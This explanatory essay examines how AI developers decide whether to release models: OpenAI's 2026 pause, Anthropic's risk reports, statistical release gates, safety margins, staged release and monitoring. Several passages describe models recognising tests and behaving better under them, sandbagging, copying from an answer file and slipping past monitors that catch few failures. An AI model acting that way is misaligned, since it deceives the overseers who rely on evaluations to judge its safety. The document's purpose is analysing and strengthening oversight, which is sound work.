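OpenAI slowed its model development in the summer of 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons: an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and preliminary evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. No published score triggered the decision. The company stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. In mid-August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

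OpenAI had decided on 7 August that Astra might have critical capabilities. After further tests, it confirmed the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. The framework calls for a halt on a Critical model until the company has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI let some Astra training continue in environments that met its new security requirements and kept a significant amount of other work paused. Outsiders can't tell from a threshold written in words whether the company acted on time or let work resume too soon.

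In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the 2025 framework as the foundation of its approach, but the August announcement promised a revision. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration because new capabilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

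### Anthropic's move to risk reports

Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, relied on tests specified in advance. It also called for a buffer large enough that the tests would flag a model before a sixfold increase in scale took it past a threshold. In October 2024 the company replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. It also dropped the sixfold figure, because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be.

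Ruling out a capability also became harder. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that the determination required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It published a separate report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work.

Version 3.0 of the policy, released two weeks later, made reports of this kind the centre of the system. Every three to six months, Anthropic now publishes a risk report covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. The report sets out the evidence on capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards, the remaining risk, and why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk. Crossing a threshold still determines how strong a safety argument Anthropic recommends that the whole industry require. But Anthropic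 says it can't commit to meeting those recommendations alone while competitors go ahead without them.

Three of the four updates since then have revised the definition of a threshold. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, changed the definition for automated research. If AI tools sped up research dramatically while other factors slowed it by as much, the overall pace would stay the same and the threshold would not count as crossed. Anthropic logs and explains these changes. However, the policy sets no score in advance, so readers can't recalculate the verdict under the old and new wording, as Epstein's readers could for the medical benchmark AusClinBench.

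The present text requires a delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the automated-research threshold:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

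In other cases the company "would strongly consider pausing". Since version 3.1 the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit, a provision that does not oblige it to pause.

### Fixed gates and overall judgement

A release threshold fixed in advance commits a company before it knows which result will suit it. If the developer in the running example registers a rule of at most one failure in 555 requests, and the model fails twice, anyone with the log can see that the model should not be released, without having to assess the company's motives or expertise. Commercial pressure is greatest just before a release, when the company has spent the money and a rival may be about to launch, and this is also when a phrase such as "acceptable risk" is easiest to interpret loosely.

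*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many of the policies used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as a pause. The paper recommends that each company state its tolerance as a probability and severity of harm, and derive pairs of thresholds from it, so that if a measure of risk reaches one level, a measure of the safeguards has to reach another or development stops. It argues that a company without an explicit tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't examine that tolerance and won't notice if the company loosens it.

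These scores cover companies' written commitments before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. The criteria favor explicit thresholds by design, so a low score means that a policy is hard to audit, not necessarily that the company makes worse decisions.

The argument for overall judgement is that a test measures only what its designers thought of. OpenAI's pause followed an incident that a rule based only on benchmark scores would have missed. One transcript in which a model finds the answer file and copies from it can justifiably outweigh hundreds of passing results. Experts can also combine evidence that doesn't share a scale, such as interviews with red-teamers, signs of deception in a model's reasoning, and the strength of the company's security. For catastrophic harms, they have little choice but to use judgement, because no feasible number of clean tests can show that the rate of harm is low enough.

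An open-ended review is also harder to overfit than a published gate, which gives developers a single score to tune against.

A company can keep most of both advantages if it lets experts block a model that has passed the test but not release one that has failed. The chance of a false pass then remains at most 5%, because a veto can only reduce the number of releases. If experts can also overrule failures, and do so for one failed model in ten regardless of its merits, a model at the threshold has a 5% chance of passing the test and a further 9.5% chance of release after failing it, or 14.5% in total. OpenAI's process allows experts to overrule the test in either direction, since the advisory group may order a deeper investigation after a model crosses an indicative threshold and then conclude that it lacks the capability. That conclusion may well be right, but the error rate of the automated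 test is no longer the error rate of the whole process.

### When a valid bound does not support release

Even a valid 95% bound below 1% applies only to the mixture of requests in the test. A model might fail on 0.2% of plainly worded requests and 5% of those presented as fiction. If fiction makes up 5% of the test, the true failure rate there is 0.44%, and a pass is correct. If fiction makes up 30% of harmful requests after release, the rate rises to 1.64%, even though the model's failure rate on each kind of request is unchanged.

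The developer can correct for such a change if it knows the new mix of requests and has tested enough of each kind, but not if some kinds were missing from the test. If 2% of the harmful requests in use are of a new kind and the model fails on all of them, the overall failure rate is nearly 3%, even if it is 1% on the rest.

Tools change what a model can do as well as what people ask of it. A model that can't finish a task in conversation may manage it with a code interpreter and an hour to work. Google DeepMind therefore tries to test models with the software and computing time that later systems will probably have. OpenAI tests versions that almost never refuse, at the strongest settings and with the best supporting software available, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what people will get out of the model. A confidence bound doesn't cover the gap between the test result and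 what people could achieve, because it accounts for chance in the choice of tasks but not for limits in the testers' skill and equipment. OpenAI also treats a change in deployment, such as releasing a model's weights, as a reason to test again, even if the model is the same.

Attackers are a harder case because they choose requests in response to the safeguard. Repetition alone raises their chance of success. If each harmful request had an independent 1% chance of succeeding, a user who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from refusals and share what works, so their requests become concentrated where the model is weakest. An average over requests written before release is a poor guide to how the safeguard will perform against them. The developer can hire skilled people to attack the model and adapt as they go, but the result applies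 to attackers with similar skills and time. Anthropic expects its protections against weapons misuse to hold, but makes no guarantee about "an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers".

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model recognises 90% of the holdout requests as test items and refuses all of those, but fails on 5% of the rest. Its measured failure rate is 0.5%, which gives it a 23% chance of passing the 555-request test. If it never mistakes a real user for a tester, its failure rate in use is 5%. Keeping the requests secret doesn't help, because a request can be new to a model and still look like a test. Adding more requests of the same sort only makes the estimate of the 0.5% rate more precise.

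The companies acknowledge this problem but have not solved it. Anthropic warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing, and wants outside reviewers who know how evaluations can mislead. OpenAI's framework covers sandbagging, in which a model performs differently on a test than it would in real conditions. The remedy is either a testing method that overcomes sandbagging or a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do if it weren't holding back. That estimate rests on an assumption about how much the model has hidden, so it is not a statistical confidence bound.

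### How well offline scores predict results in use

For ordinary product updates, companies can measure the gap between test and use directly by running A/B tests, which randomly give some users the old version and others the new one. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) asks when offline scores predict A/B test results well enough for a team to release a change without running one.

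The usual check on an offline test is whether its grades agree with human grades. Schultzberg shows that this doesn't settle the matter, because the team needs to know whether changes that raise the score also improve the outcome for users. The proposed gate learns this from a log of earlier launches:

1. For each past change, record its effect on the offline score and its effect on users in an A/B test.
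2. Subtract the variation that comes from sampling noise in both measurements.
3. Estimate how well the true effect on the score predicts the true effect on users.
4. Release a new change if the estimated chance that it does not help users is at most α, drop it if the chance that it does help is at most α, and otherwise run an A/B test.

In Schultzberg's main example, an AI agent answers customers' questions and the outcome is the share of problems it resolves. The true effects on the score explain 60% of the variation in the true effects on resolution. Sampling noise would lower that figure to 24% in the raw log, so a team that didn't correct for it might dismiss a useful test.

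Even with a 60% relationship, the gate sends 80% of changes to an A/B test on users, releases 14% without one and drops 6%. Each extra point on the offline score predicts only about 0.09 points more problems resolved, and the actual effect typically differs from the prediction by about 0.22 points. With α at 10%, a change has to raise the score by 2.94 points before the team can release it without an A/B test.

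Those figures apply to a team that knows the true relationship, but in practice the team has to estimate it from the log. Schultzberg simulated 1,000 logs to see how often more than 5% of the changes released by the estimated gate would be false releases, meaning changes that don't help users.

| Past launches in the log | Average false-release rate | Logs whose gate exceeds the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
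| 100 | 3.3% | 20% |
| 200 | 3.0% | 13% |
| 400 | 2.7% | 6% |

The average is well below the limit at every size, but a team has only one log, and with 100 launches it has a one in five chance of getting a gate that exceeds the limit. The worst simulated gate had a false-release rate of 16.8%. Split conformal prediction has the same weakness when a developer sets a single cut-off. The first column counts launches that had both an offline result and an A/B test, regardless of how many items each test contained. A team that launched one comparable change a week would need almost eight years to collect 400.

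The simulated conditions also favor the gate more than real ones would, because the data follow the bell-curve model that the gate assumes. The gate further requires past and future changes to be of the same type. Schultzberg constructs an example with two types of change, in which the score predicts nothing within either type but explains 81% of the variation when the two are pooled. A gate fitted to the pooled data and applied to the weaker type has a false-release rate of 10.6%, compared with the nominal 5%.

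Graders can also bias the comparison if they are more accurate on one version than the other. In Schultzberg's example, a grader recognises 90% of good answers from the old version and 87% of those from the new one, and correctly rejects 95% of bad answers from both. A real improvement of 2 percentage points then appears as a loss of 0.25 points.

Schultzberg applied the gate to real data from 183 experiments in which the website Upworthy had shown readers different headlines for the same article. A language model rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get. The ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in clicks, which isn't surprising because clarity and clicks are different measures. The gate would have required an improvement of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so it sent every change to an A/B test. The example is useful mainly because it shows that the gate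 released no changes when the evidence for the offline score was poor.

A safety team can use this approach for mild and common harms, such as wrong answers about a refund, but not for the harms in the companies' frameworks. Nobody should randomly expose users to a possibly dangerous model to find out whether a score predicts disaster, and disasters are too rare to show up in a hundred launches.

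### Safety margins

A developer can allow for the gap by making the test stricter than the policy. If it believes the failure rate in use will be at most three times the rate in the test, it can require the test to show a rate below a third of 1%. That takes 898 requests without a failure instead of 299. The chance of passing a model whose failure rate in use exceeds 1% is then at most 5%, provided the factor of three is right. If attackers raise the failure rate fivefold, a model whose true rate under test conditions was below a third of 1% can still exceed 1% after release.

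Past releases are the best source for the factor, since a company can compare each model's failure rate before release with the rate that monitoring found afterwards. Three or four such comparisons would show whether a factor of three is plausible, though they couldn't show that the next model will stay within it. Such a factor can be hard to justify, as Anthropic found with the sixfold buffer it abandoned. One set of its evaluations had not been designed to establish the buffer, and its techniques couldn't predict with confidence how capabilities would grow.

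### Staged release

Releasing a model to a small group first limits harm while the developer gathers evidence from real use. If its governance body accepts the risk, Google DeepMind allows a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, before the full capability assessment.

Evidence from an early release stage applies to a wider release only if later users resemble the early ones, and developers choose trusted testers because they don't resemble attackers. A month without incidents among 500 vetted companies provides some evidence about accidents but very little about deliberate misuse. A random 1% of the public is a better sample, though attackers may wait for the full release or may not yet have found a method that works. The developer also needs harms to become visible before the next stage begins and must be able to withdraw the model. It can't withdraw published weights,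 so for an open-weight model every stage has to come before publication.

### Monitoring

Monitoring provides data from actual use, which a test before release can't. A developer can use a betting test in reverse, as an alarm, by betting against the claim that the failure rate in use is at most 1%. If the claim stays true, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. If the bets are set for a 3% failure rate and the model does fail 3% of the time, the alarm comes after roughly 270 harmful requests on average. About eight of those requests will have succeeded by then, which may be tolerable for crude malicious software but would not be for a biological weapon.

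The calculation assumes that the developer sees every failure. If the monitor detects only three failures in ten, a true failure rate of 3% looks like 0.9%, and the alarm will probably not go off. The monitor is most likely to miss new methods of attack, for the same reason that the original test missed them.

OpenAI's August announcement describes a system that monitors models during training and internal use. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. An hour is quick for a human organisation,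 but a cyberattack can move faster, so OpenAI also isolates these systems from the internet and other networks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out different protections for each stage: sandboxes during research, close monitoring of internal use, and defences against misuse at scale after release.

If a team releases every change that passes a gate based on offline scores, without A/B testing any of them, it won't notice when the scores stop predicting results. Schultzberg's remedy is to A/B test a random share of the changes that pass the gate.

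The developer in the running example can do much the same with its monitor, by having people read a random sample of the conversations the monitor did *not* flag. If 299 of these contain no harmful answers, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all unflagged conversations do. But most unflagged conversations will contain only harmless requests, so this result provides little information about the failure rate on harmful ones. To estimate that rate, reviewers have to find enough harmful requests in the sample. If one conversation in a thousand contains a harmful request, they would have to read about 299,000 conversations to find 299.
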